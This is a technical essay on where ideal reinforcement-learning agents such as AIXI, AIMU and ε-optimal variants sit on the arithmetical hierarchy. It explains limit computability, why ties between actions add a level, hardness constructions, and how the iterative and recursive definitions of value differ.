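# How uncomputable are ideal agents? AIXI, reflective agents and infra-Bayesian physicalism on the arithmetical hierarchy

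## Levels of incomputability and the agents to be placed on them

An ideal agent is a mathematical definition of a decision-maker that acts as well as its information allows, with no limit on how much it may compute. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, however fast. Other ideal agents are also uncomputable, but to different degrees. An ordinary program can approach some of them through better and better guesses, but not others. Logicians measure these differences with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by their logical form.

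Unlike a real machine, AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on, as a player stands outside a chessboard. Several later designs put the agent inside its world, and it is an open question how much less computable this makes them.

### A program that may revise its answer

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it ever stops. No program can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. If a program H could, then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

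A program that may revise its answer can eventually settle on the truth about whether a given program p halts. It starts by answering "no", then simulates p one step at a time and repeats "no" after each step. If p halts, it switches permanently to "yes". When p halts at step 4,000, the first 4,000 answers, counting the opening "no", are wrong and all later ones are right. When p never halts, every answer is right. The answer changes at most once, but a user who sees "no" after a million steps can't tell whether it is final. Nor can anyone compute in advance how long to wait, because running the simulation for that long and reading off the answer would solve the halting problem.

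A problem is limit computable if some program produces an endless sequence of guesses for it that are all correct from some point on. For the halting problem, the guess needs to change at most once, but the definition permits any finite number of changes. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer is good if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

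### Counting quantifiers

"p halts" means that there is a number s such that p has stopped after s steps. A program can check any single s, so the only difficulty is that the search over s is unbounded. "p halts on every input" means that for every input x there is a number s such that p, started on x, has stopped after s steps. Checking this takes more, since it requires an unbounded search for each of infinitely many inputs.

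The hierarchy generalises this. A set A of natural numbers is Σ⁰ₙ if some computable relation η satisfies

k ∈ A ⟺ ∃k₁ ∀k₂ ∃k₃ … Qkₙ η(k, k₁, …, kₙ)

with n alternating quantifiers, the first of them "there is" (the last, Q, is whichever kind the alternation reaches). A set is Π⁰ₙ if its complement is Σ⁰ₙ, which amounts to starting with "for all", and it is Δ⁰ₙ if it is both. Programs, strings and records of past events all count as numbers once one fixes a coding. Only alternations matter: two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, and a quantifier over finitely many cases adds nothing, since a program can go through them all.

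The halting problem is Σ⁰₁, and "halts on every input" is Π⁰₂. The Δ⁰₁ sets are those a program can decide, because it can search for a witness of membership and a witness of non-membership at once, and it must find one of them. Σ⁰ₙ is strictly inside Δ⁰ₙ₊₁, which is strictly inside Σ⁰ₙ₊₁.

Post's theorem connects quantifiers with oracles, imaginary devices that instantly answer every question of one fixed kind. It states that a set is Σ⁰ₙ exactly when a machine can list its members with an oracle for the hardest Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ problems, so each further quantifier corresponds to a stronger oracle. The Δ⁰₂ problems, for instance, are those a machine can decide with an oracle for the halting problem.

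Δ⁰₂ is also the highest level that a machine with no oracle can compute in the limit. Suppose that, for each k, a program's guesses about whether k is in A eventually settle on the right answer. Then k is in A exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ⁰₂ condition. Because the guesses settle, k is also in A exactly when every stage is followed by another guess of "yes", which is a Π⁰₂ condition. Anything limit computable is therefore Δ⁰₂.

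Conversely, for any Δ⁰₂ set A, a program can guess whether k is in A and eventually settle on the right answer. Both "k is in A" and "k is not in A" have the form "there is an a such that for all b ...". The program lists the candidate values of a for both claims, removes a candidate whenever some b refutes it, and guesses the claim that the first remaining candidate belongs to. It eventually removes every false candidate listed before the first true one, and it never removes the true one. "Halts on every input" is not Δ⁰₂, so any program that guesses whether p has this property must, for some p, settle on the wrong answer or keep changing its guess forever.

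Showing that a problem is Δ⁰₃ gives only an upper bound on its difficulty, and the problem might still be easy. A lower bound requires a proof of hardness. A set A is Σ⁰ₙ-hard if for every Σ⁰ₙ set B there is a computable function f such that k is in B exactly when f(k) is in A, so anyone who had the answers for A could use f to decide B. The halting problem is Σ⁰₁-hard because some m satisfies η(k, m) exactly when a program that tries every m in turn and stops at the first success halts. Hardness for Π⁰ₙ is defined the same way.

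### Real numbers and policies

An agent's probabilities and expected rewards are real numbers, and no program can write out most real numbers in full. Leike and Hutter therefore extend the hierarchy to real-valued functions by comparing their values with rational numbers. The level of a function f from strings to real numbers is the level of the set of all pairs (x, q), with q rational, for which f(x) is greater than q. If this set is Σ⁰₁, f is lower semicomputable, which means a program can produce guesses that only rise towards f(x), with no known bound on the remaining error. If the set is Δ⁰₂, f is limit computable, and the guesses may move up and down as they converge.

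A good example is the probability that a universal machine, fed with random bits as its program, prints something that begins with the string x. To approximate it, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length of p) to a total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls and converges to the right number, but at any stage another long-running program may still be about to print x. This probability is the prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as a universal starting point for prediction, and AIXI's beliefs are a version of it.

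Authors define "computable" differently. Leike and Hutter's definition requires a program to decide every comparison of f(x) with q. A common, weaker definition requires only that a program approximate f(x) to any requested precision. Let f(x) be 2⁻ᵗ if program x halts at step t, and 0 if it never halts. A program can approximate f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ by running x for n steps. But f(x) is greater than 0 exactly when x halts, so no program can decide whether f(x) is greater than 0. The weaker definition is more natural for an agent that acts on estimates, and the two definitions differ in the same way at each higher level. Leike and Hutter note in a footnote that their results also hold under a slightly different definition, for which they cite a thesis by Manlio Valenti. The difference still matters because deciding whether two values are exactly equal is harder than estimating either of them,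 and an agent can face this problem when it must choose the best of several actions.

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. If it is deterministic, we can describe it without real numbers, as the set of pairs (h, a) such that the agent takes action a after history h. Leike and Hutter show that a policy which is Σ⁰ₙ or Π⁰ₙ is also Δ⁰ₙ. The agent takes exactly one of finitely many actions, so confirming that it takes a different action also confirms that it does not take a. This is why the upper bounds for agents are stated as Δ classes.

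### Environments, beliefs and AIXI

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means that it learns from reward. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions drive its motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. A policy maps each history to an action. An environment ν assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions taken, and a percept never depends on later actions.

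Rewards over an endless future may add up to infinity, so the agent multiplies the reward at time t by a discount γₜ, where the discounts have a finite sum. Γₜ is the sum of the discounts from t onwards. With geometric discounting at 0.99 per step, all rewards more than 459 steps ahead together carry less than one per cent of Γₜ. A long enough finite stretch of the future therefore determines the value to any precision, so an infinite future does not by itself prevent approximation.

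The environments in AIXI's beliefs are semimeasures, which need not be probability measures. A semimeasure assigns the empty string a value of at most 1, and assigns every string at least the sum of the values of its one-symbol extensions. In a probability measure, both inequalities are equalities. They can be strict in a semimeasure because programs can stop producing output. For example, a program might flip a fair coin, print the result, and, if the result is 1, loop forever without printing anything more. The string "1" then has probability one half, but "10" and "11" both have probability zero. Leike and Hutter informally interpret this loss of probability as the environment ending.

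It would be tidier to admit only programs that never fall silent, but no program can list exactly those. "For every n, the program eventually prints an nth symbol" has the same form as "halts on every input". The lower semicomputable semimeasures, by contrast, do admit a list. AIXI's belief, the universal mixture ξ, is a weighted sum over all environments of this kind:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

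The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment takes as given. The sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments ν, and the weight w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν on a fixed universal machine. Any universal machine can be used, but some hardness results hold only for a specially built one. The mixture is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it mixes over, and like many members of that class it is a semimeasure but not a measure.

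The argument for such a belief is that it learns well. Leike and Hutter report that, for data from any computable source, Solomonoff's method makes at most E + O(√E) prediction errors, where E is the number of errors a predictor that knew the source would make.

To act, the agent needs the value of its best course after a history h. For an environment ν, this optimal value satisfies

V∗(h) = max{a} Σ{e} ν(e | h, a) · (γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V∗(hae)) / Γₜ

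The braces show what each operation ranges over, r is the reward within the percept e, and hae is the history extended by one step. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward from each possible percept to the value of acting optimally from then on, and weights the result by the percept's probability. It takes the action with the largest total. Unfolding the formula gives alternating maxima over actions and sums over percepts up to some horizon m, and the optimal value is the limit as m grows. Where ν is not a full measure, the missing probability contributes nothing, so a world that stops gives zero reward from then on.

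An agent that is optimal for a given semimeasure ν is called AINU. It takes an action with the highest value under ν, breaking ties arbitrarily. AIXI is the special case where ν is the mixture ξ. AIMU is the special case where the agent already knows the true environment, a computable measure μ, and so ν is μ.

### What a level is good for

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable. They argue that an ideal is meant to show researchers how to solve the learning problem in principle, and that it does not help if an ordinary machine cannot approximate it. In an earlier paper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), they call a model that fails this test "useless to guide practical research".

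They posit this without proving it, and AIXI's record is evidence against the strong wording. Their upper bound for exact AIXI is one level above Δ⁰₂, yet they credit AIXI with inspiring impressive applications and cite the Monte Carlo version that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. Its builders replaced the universal class of environments with a much smaller one and sampled possible futures instead of going through them all; they did not run a limit-computing procedure. An ideal can evidently guide practice without any program that converges to it. The requirement is more convincing as a dividing line, because with more computation a program's guesses eventually match a limit-computable agent's choices, while there are agents beyond Δ⁰₂ for which no program's guesses do so in every case.

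A limit-computable agent may converge as slowly as the halting program, whose longest waiting time over all programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. Levels at the bottom of the hierarchy don't measure running time either. Perfect chess is Δ⁰₁ because exhaustive search of the game tree solves it, and sorting a list of names is also Δ⁰₁. Leike and Hutter cite two planning problems that are both Δ⁰₁, although complexity theorists place them far apart. Planning in a Markov decision process, where the current state tells the agent all it needs to know, is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. When the agent sees the state only partly, deciding whether some policy beats a given expected value is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory, at least over a fixed finite horizon. Someone who wants to build an agent needs these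 finer distinctions, but the arithmetical hierarchy is used to determine first whether any program could do the job, or approach it, given unlimited time.

### Agents inside their own world

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. Leike calls this setup dualistic and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game. He notes that real agents are often "embedded in (and computed by) the environment". An embedded agent's own computation is part of the world it models.

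A robot might be able to open its casing and replace the chip that selects its actions. In the Cartesian formula, the robot's policy is a fixed function, and the value of every future is calculated assuming that the same agent will keep choosing the best available action. The environment may stop responding to those choices, and an agent such as AIXI could come to believe that tampering with the chip leads to low rewards. But nothing in the formula represents the fact that a different function now selects the actions. An embedded robot's model of the world would include the chip, and the robot could work out what a robot with the new chip would do.

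Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, so no computable world contains a working AIXI. Leike sees no evidence that the physical universe is incomputable, and if he is right that it is computable, an exact AIXI could not exist in it. Every measure among the environments in ξ is also computable, so none of them reproduces AIXI's choices exactly, and AIXI has no exact hypothesis about a world that contains itself or a copy of itself. One could widen the class of environments to include such worlds, but the agent that is optimal for the wider class may be harder to compute than anything in it, and so be outside the class again. Leike observes that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. If that were always so, each attempt to include the agent in its own class of environments would require an agent higher in the hierarchy, without end.

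An agent that is part of its world need not climb the hierarchy forever to model itself. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that may consult the same oracle, allow an agent and its model of itself to sit at one level, and some of these oracles are limit computable. Infra-Bayesian agents replace the single prior with sets of probability measures, which can describe a world only in part, and they optimize for the worst case. The physicalist version of the theory removes the boundary between agent and environment, and its hypotheses include claims about which computations the physical world runs. There are also fully computable designs, which sit at the bottom of the hierarchy but give up some of what makes AIXI ideal. All of these agents differ from AIXI in what they believe or how they choose, and not only in whether they are part of their environment. A higher level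 for one of them would therefore not by itself show that embedding is the cause. To show that, one has to find the step in the agent's definition that adds the quantifier.

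## Where AIXI sits and why

To choose an action, AIXI averages over environments, conditions the average on its history, searches for the best future course, and compares the actions it could take now. Any of these steps could add a quantifier. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is Δ⁰₃, one level above what an ordinary program can compute in the limit, and that an agent whose value is allowed to be within a small ε of the best is Δ⁰₂. The extra level comes from comparing actions, because two actions may have exactly the same value.

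### Beliefs

The universal mixture ξ is Σ⁰₁ because a program can approximate it from below, as it can Solomonoff's prior, by running more and more environments for longer and longer. The program can also approximate each weight 2^(−K(ν)) from below, since finding a shorter description of ν can only increase the estimate.

It is not Δ⁰₁, and we can see why from Solomonoff's prior M, the counterpart of ξ without actions. If a program could compute M to any precision, another program could build an endless sequence of bits by always adding a bit whose probability under M, given the bits so far, is at most 0.6. Such a bit always exists, because the probabilities of the two possible bits sum to at most one. The first t bits would then have probability at most 0.6ᵗ under M, which tends to zero as t grows. But the sequence is computable, so one of the hypotheses in M assigns probability 1 to every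 bit of it. That hypothesis has a fixed positive weight w, so the probability under M can never fall below w.

To predict, an agent needs conditional probabilities, which are ratios. The probability that y follows x is M(xy | x) = M(xy)/M(x). Suppose the programs found so far that print x have a total weight of 1/8, and programs with half of that weight print a 1 next. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 1/2. If another program of weight 1/8 prints x followed by a 0, the estimate drops to 1/4. If a program of weight 1/4 later prints x followed by a 1, the estimate rises to 5/8. The estimates converge because both totals converge and M(x) is never zero, but they move up and down on the way.

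Leike and Hutter express this with two formulas, in which φ(x, k) is the lower bound on M(x) at stage k:

M(xy | x) > q ⟺ ∀m ∃k φ(xy, k)/φ(x, m) > q ⟺ ∃k ∃m₀ ∀m ≥ m₀ φ(xy, k)/φ(x, m) > q

One formula is Π⁰₂ and the other Σ⁰₂, which together give Δ⁰₂. The equivalences can fail when the ratio is exactly q, so they support only the weaker definition of limit computability, which requires a program just to approximate the number. That definition is enough for everything that follows.

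No method can approximate M's conditional probabilities from below, with guesses that never fall. Leike and Hutter reproduce a short proof of this by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose some program could. Then another program could start from any string, search for an extension after which M gives 0 a probability above one half, and append a 1. The search always ends, because after a long enough run of zeros M gives another zero a high probability. Repeating this produces a computable sequence, and on any computable sequence M's probability for the actual next bit tends to one. But on this sequence that probability is below one half at infinitely many places, which is a contradiction.

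AIXI includes environments that may stop producing output, which helps keep its level in the arithmetical hierarchy low. Solomonoff proposed rescaling M so that the probabilities of the next symbol sum to one, and the result is still Δ⁰₂. If one instead counts only the programs that print forever, Leike and Hutter show that the resulting "measure mixture" is Π⁰₂ and, for a specially built universal machine, not Δ⁰₂. Their machine runs every ordinary program in two versions, one of which flips all the output bits. Ordinary programs then contribute equally to a string and to the string with all its bits flipped, so any remaining difference reveals whether one particular added program prints forever.

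### Values

The optimal value is also a ratio. After a history h of t − 1 steps it is

V∗(h) = N(h) / (ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁) · Γₜ)

where the numerator is

N(h) = lim{m→∞} max{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} Σ{i=t…m} γᵢ rᵢ ν(e₁…eᵢ ‖ a₁…aᵢ)

For a fixed horizon m, a program can calculate the numerator from its lower bounds on ν with finitely many sums, products and maxima. Rewards and probabilities are never negative, so neither raising a bound on ν nor extending the horizon can lower the result. A single unbounded search can therefore cover both running time and horizons, which makes N(h) lower semicomputable. The denominator is also lower semicomputable if the discount function is. The value is then Δ⁰₂ for the same reason as the conditional probabilities, and neither the infinite future nor the search for the best policy adds a level.

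*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that the optimal value before any conditioning is lower semicomputable for a broad class of nonnegative utility functions. It also shows that the standard value function generally loses this property when rewards can be negative. If an environment can spare the agent a loss by ceasing to produce output, then discovering that it continues may lower the estimate of the value.

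### Ties

Suppose that after some history the agent has two actions, α and β, and a program produces these approximations of their values:

- for α: 1/2 + (−1)ᵏ 2⁻ᵏ at stage k
- for β: 1/2 at every stage

The approximations for α are 0, 0.75, 0.375, 0.5625, 0.46875 and so on. At odd stages β looks better, and at even stages α does. An agent that always follows the current estimates therefore switches actions at every stage, even though both sequences of estimates converge. Both actions are worth exactly 1/2, so either is optimal, but no finite number of stages is enough to prove this. At stage 1,000, the estimates might still converge to 1/2 and 1/2 + 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

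The agent can fail to settle only when actions tie exactly for the highest value. If α were worth 0.51 and β 0.5, the estimates would eventually stay within 0.004 of the true values, and from then on α would always have the higher estimate.

"α is strictly better than β" means that there are rational numbers q < q′ and a stage s such that, at every stage from s on, the estimate for α is above q′ and the estimate for β is below q. This is a Σ⁰₂ statement. "α is at least as good as β" denies that β is strictly better, so it is Π⁰₂. To get a definite policy, Leike and Hutter break ties using a fixed order of preference over the actions. The agent takes an action if it is strictly better than every action earlier in the order and at least as good as every later one. This rule is the conjunction of a Σ⁰₂ condition and a Π⁰₂ condition, so it is Δ⁰₃.

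With two actions and ties going to α, the histories at which the agent takes α form a Π⁰₂ set, so one question to an oracle for Σ⁰₂ problems settles each choice. Most Δ⁰₃ problems are much harder than this. However, the Δ⁰₃ bound applies only to agents that break ties in an orderly way, and the definition of AIXI permits any choice in a tie. If ties occur at infinitely many histories, an agent could break them according to an arbitrary infinite sequence of bits, and its policy could lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. "AIXI is Δ⁰₃" therefore means that at least one policy that qualifies as AIXI is Δ⁰₃.

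Leaving out the division does not by itself save a level. At a given history, the values of α and β have the same denominator, so the agent only needs to compare the two numerators, whose approximations never fall. Wyeth and Hutter use this to reduce the choice after any history to maximizing an unconditioned expression. But two rising sequences can still overtake each other forever. Suppose the bound for α moves to 0, 3/8 and 15/32 at stages 1, 3 and 5, and the bound for β moves to 1/4, 7/16 and 31/64 at stages 2, 4 and 6. Each update puts a different action in the lead, and both bounds approach 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter say that their result does not directly improve on the earlier one for ε-optimal agents, and it does not remove the exact agent's ties.

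### Settling for almost the best

An ε-optimal policy is one whose value is within ε of the best possible value after every history. Suppose the agent in the example ignores differences of up to 1/100, so it switches only when the other action leads by more than that. It starts with β at stage 1 and switches at every stage up to stage 6, where α leads by 1/64. At stage 7, β leads by only 1/128, so the agent stays with α, and no later lead is large enough to make it switch again.

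This works for any estimates that converge. The agent could switch between two actions forever only if the difference between their estimated values rose above 1/100 and fell below −1/100 infinitely often, which a convergent sequence cannot do. The agent therefore settles on one action without ever determining whether the two are tied, so its choice is limit computable. That action may be the worse one, but by no more than 1/100.

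In Leike and Hutter's proof, the agent estimates every action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. This limits the loss from a single decision if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent will make small errors later too, and these add up. Shrinking the tolerance over time, for example to ε/2^(t+1) at step t, keeps the total loss below ε without changing the policy's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter also note that ε can go to zero over time at any computable rate. The agent's value then converges to the optimal value, so it is as good as AIXI for most purposes, and its policy remains Δ⁰₂.

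Requiring exact optimality also raises AIMU, which knows its environment, by one level. If the environment is a computable measure and the discount is computable, a program can calculate the value to any precision by ignoring the distant future. ε-optimal AIMU is therefore Δ⁰₁, or computable, but exact AIMU is only Δ⁰₂. For example, suppose action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and action β does the same except that the reward is 1 at the step when program x halts. The actions tie exactly when x never halts, so an agent that prefers α in ties would have to solve the halting problem.

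The pattern extends to agents with other goals. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents maximize what they learn about the environment rather than reward. Over a finite horizon their values are Δ⁰₂, so Leike and Hutter place the exact agents at Δ⁰₃ and the ε-optimal ones at Δ⁰₂. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp alternates between exploring in this way and acting like AIXI. It is Δ⁰₃, and Leike and Hutter expect but have not proved that it is not limit computable. They get a limit-computable agent by replacing both of its components with nearly optimal ones. Unlike AIXI, this agent is guaranteed to be "weakly asymptotically optimal" under suitable discounting, meaning that its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable stochastic environment.

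### Lower bounds

The results so far have been upper bounds, except for those on M. To prove that no AIXI is computable, Leike and Hutter assume that one is and build an environment μ around it. As long as the agent does what this AIXI would do, μ gives it a reward of 0. From the first time it does anything else, μ gives it a reward of 1 forever. Since this AIXI is computable by assumption, μ is computable too, so it is one of the environments in ξ, with some positive weight, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

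When AIXI acts in μ, it follows its own policy by definition, so it receives 0 at every step. By a general theorem, a Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it is following, so AIXI's estimate of its future reward tends to 0 and eventually drops below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By then μ has assigned probability 1 to every percept, so its posterior weight is still at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Any other action in μ would give the maximum reward from then on, so AIXI estimates the value of deviating to be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is more than the value of the action it takes. This contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy is optimal.

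The proof works for every universal machine and every way of breaking ties, but not for ε-optimal agents, because an agent with ε = 1/100 may ignore a gain of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

A second construction shows how ties can make an agent's policy harder to compute. The environment first outputs a random number n, written as n ones followed by a zero. If the agent then takes β, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If it takes α, the environment draws a random number i, with every i having positive probability, and runs program n on input i. If the program halts, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it receives nothing more. Taking α is therefore as good as taking β exactly when program n halts on every input, which is a Π⁰₂-complete condition. An agent that prefers α in ties takes α exactly when this condition holds, so its policy is Π⁰₂-hard and not limit computable.

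The theorem depends on the preference for α, which Leike and Hutter fix in advance for this part of their paper. In the same environment, an agent that always takes β is also optimal, and its policy is trivially computable. The theorem therefore shows only that one optimal policy for this environment is hard to compute.

Proving the hardness of ε-optimal AIXI requires two actions whose values differ by more than ε. Leike and Hutter therefore build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until a signal encoding a number n appears. After the signal, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while action β gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts and 0 otherwise. They then define a new universal mixture ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ. Because ν and ξ behave identically up to the signal, the history is not evidence for either over the other, and their relative weights remain 4 to 1.

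If program n halts, β is better by at least 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, even if the ξ part favours α as strongly as it can. If program n does not halt, α is better by at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. With ε = 1/9, every ε-optimal policy must choose correctly in both cases, so it solves the halting problem. This argument does not depend on ties, but it does require a mixture in which ν has a large weight. On an ordinary universal machine, the weight of ν might be far too small to force a policy with that ε to choose correctly.

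The published results for AIXI, and the one for optimal agents in general, hold under these conditions:

| Result | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| Some exact AIXI is Δ⁰₃ | Every universal machine |
| For every ε > 0, some ε-optimal AIXI is Δ⁰₂ | Every universal machine |
| No exact AIXI is computable | Every universal machine, however the agent breaks ties |
| Every ε-optimal AIXI is Σ⁰₁-hard for some ε > 0 | A specially built machine |
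| An optimal policy is Π⁰₂-hard | A specially built environment, with a fixed preference in ties |

The choice of universal machine can greatly affect AIXI's behavior, so we may learn little about AIXI on one machine from a result about another. Leike shows in his thesis that for any computable policy whose rewards stay bounded away from zero, there is a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy. This is compatible with the theorem that no AIXI is computable, because AIXI follows the chosen policy only while the expected reward remains above a threshold, and the environment μ removes all reward.

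### Is AIXI limit computable?

Leike and Hutter write in the abstract of their journal paper that "AIXI is not limit computable", and Leike repeats this in the abstract of his thesis. Neither work lists a theorem that establishes this for AIXI as defined there. Both list exact AIXI as Δ⁰₃ and Σ⁰₁-hard, which doesn't rule out limit computability, because the halting problem is also Σ⁰₁-hard and is limit computable. The Π⁰₂-hardness result would rule it out if it held for the mixture ξ, but it is for a specially built environment. Because ties are hard to detect, the proof of the upper bound doesn't produce a limit-computable policy, but some other method might.

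The sentence comes from the 2015 conference paper, where it had better support. In that paper, Leike and Hutter started from an older, "iterative" definition of value, which counts only the rewards in futures that never end. With that definition and an infinite discounted future, they proved that even ε-optimal AIXI is Π⁰₂-hard for a specially built machine, so AIXI is not limit computable on that machine. They attributed the failure to the ties and the iterative value. The same paper introduced the recursive value defined above and listed AIXI with that value as only Σ⁰₁-hard. In the journal version, they made the recursive value standard but kept the sentence.

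Later authors have been more careful or have worked on other questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) claims only that AIXI is not computable, which is true for every choice of universal machine. Wyeth and Hutter's result on the unconditioned value does not change the bounds for exact AIXI.

For at least one universal mixture, however, the sentence is true with the recursive value as well. Leike and Hutter state no such theorem, but a proof needs little beyond their own methods. It starts with an environment ν that defeats every limit-computing program. List all programs that output guesses about which action to take, and let each program's latest guess stand until it outputs another. The environment again outputs a random number n as a row of ones and a zero, with no reward so far. Call the resulting history hₙ, with all the earlier actions fixed in advance. Only the agent's next action matters:

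- If it takes α, the environment draws a random number i and searches for a stage after i at which program n, when asked about hₙ, guesses something other than α.
- If it takes β, the environment draws i in the same way and searches for a stage after i at which the guess is something other than β.

If the search succeeds, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever, and if not, it receives nothing more.

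Suppose that program n settles on α at hₙ. After β, every search succeeds. After α, the search fails whenever i is large enough, which has positive probability, so β is strictly better. By the same reasoning, α is strictly better if the program settles on β. Therefore no program computes an optimal policy for ν in the limit. No rule for breaking ties can help, because the actions are not tied where the program chooses wrongly.

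In a universal mixture, the other environments could easily outweigh these small differences. To prevent this, we can mix ξ equally with a mirrored copy that swaps α and β at the one action after the first zero, much as the machine described earlier ran every program with a bit-flipped twin. In the copy, α leads to whatever β leads to in ξ, and vice versa, so both actions have exactly the same value at hₙ in the mixture.

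We now give ν a weight of 1/2, and ξ and its mirrored copy 1/4 each. By a lemma of Leike and Hutter, this is again a universal mixture. The agent's later actions don't affect its rewards in ν, so it can plan them for ξ and the mirrored copy alone, and these two still contribute equally to the values of α and β. AIXI's preference at hₙ therefore depends only on ν. On this mixture, no version of AIXI is limit computable, however it breaks ties.

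For the ordinary universal machines, whether AIXI is limit computable depends on how often ties occur. If a mixture produced ties at only finitely many histories, a program could store the right action for each of them and follow its current estimates everywhere else, which would make AIXI limit computable. Leike and Hutter leave open whether such a mixture exists for the iterative version of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a modified AIXI, built on an oracle that settles its ties at random, can be approximated in the limit.

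## How the definition of value changes the level

AIXI's exact policy is one level above its value because actions can tie. Under an older definition, the value is one level higher than under the current one, although the agent is equally separate from its world in both cases.

### Rewards from worlds that end

In his 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, Hutter defined a policy's value by taking its expected total reward up to a horizon m and then letting m grow. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. They describe it as the natural extension of minimax search, a way of looking ahead in two-player games, to environments that involve chance. Before dividing by the probability of the history and the remaining discount, the optimal iterative value is

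lim{m→∞} max{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) · Σ{i=t…m} γᵢ rᵢ

The recursive value, used for AIXI so far, differs from the iterative value in one index. The recursive value multiplies the reward at step i by the probability that the history reaches step i. The iterative value multiplies every reward up to step m by the probability that the history reaches step m, then takes the limit as m goes to infinity. If ν is a measure, no probability is lost, so the two values agree. If ν is only a semimeasure, the world can end, and the iterative value then excludes every reward received before the end.

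Suppose that action α gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. The recursive value of α is a hundred times that of β. But the iterative value of α is 0, because no history that begins with α reaches step 2. The iterative agent therefore takes β and receives a hundredth of the reward α would have given, so it does not maximize expected reward.

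Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever, but conditioning normally requires rescaling the remaining probabilities, which the agent does not do. If an action leads to endless maximum reward with probability 1/2 and ends the world otherwise, its iterative value is 1/2, whereas conditioning on survival would give 1.

The iterative agent can also depart from its earlier plans. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at step 1 and must choose at step 2 between a safe action, which pays 0.4, and a risky one, which pays 1 with probability one half and otherwise ends the world. Both steps have the same discount, and no later step pays anything. At step 1, the agent values the safe course at 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the risky one at ½ · (1 + 1) = 1, because even the first reward counts only if the world survives. At step 2, the calculation no longer includes the first reward, so the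 risky action is worth 0.5 and the safe one 0.4, and the agent takes the risk. With the recursive value, the risky course is better at both steps.

### The extra quantifier

A longer horizon can only add to the numerator of the recursive value, but it can also subtract from the numerator of the iterative value. Suppose a world gives a reward of 1 at every step and ends after a million steps. Its iterative total f(m) for horizon m rises until m reaches a million, then falls to zero. Someone who has looked only a million steps ahead can't distinguish this world from one that continues.

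Let φ(m, k) be the lower bound on f(m) at stage k of its computation, and ψ(ℓ) the lower bound on the denominator at stage ℓ. Then the iterative value is below q exactly when

∃p < q ∃ℓ ∃m₀ ∀m ≥ m₀ ∀k φ(m, k) ≤ p · ψ(ℓ)

This is a Σ⁰₂ condition. The p leaves a margin for the case where the value is exactly q, and Leike and Hutter's formula omits it. "The value is at least q" is therefore Π⁰₂. Confirming it requires checking at infinitely many horizons that enough probability remains, and each check is an unbounded search.

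This puts the iterative value in Δ⁰₃, one level above the recursive value, which is in Δ⁰₂. As before, an ε-optimal policy has the same level as the value, and an exactly optimal one may be one level higher. Iterative AIXI is therefore Δ⁰₄, and some ε-optimal version of it is Δ⁰₃. The extra level requires both an endless future and worlds that may end. With a fixed finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter get the same levels as for the recursive value.

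They also show that ε-optimality doesn't bring the iterative agent down to Δ⁰₂. They adapt the environment that makes ε-optimal AIXI Σ⁰₁-hard. After the signal that encodes n, α again gives a reward of 1/2 forever. β now gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the environment produces the t-th reward only once program n has halted on each of the inputs up to t. If program n halts on every input, β has an iterative value of 1. If it doesn't halt on some input, the environment stops there and β has a value of 0. With the same mixture weights as before, every 1/9-optimal agent must determine whether program n halts on every input, so the agent is Π⁰₂-hard on that mixture and therefore not limit computable.

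Discounting protects the recursive agent from this construction. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the agent loses less than a ten-thousandth of the value of β if the failure comes at the thousandth input, so it can ignore late failures. The iterative agent, by contrast, loses everything no matter how late the failure comes.

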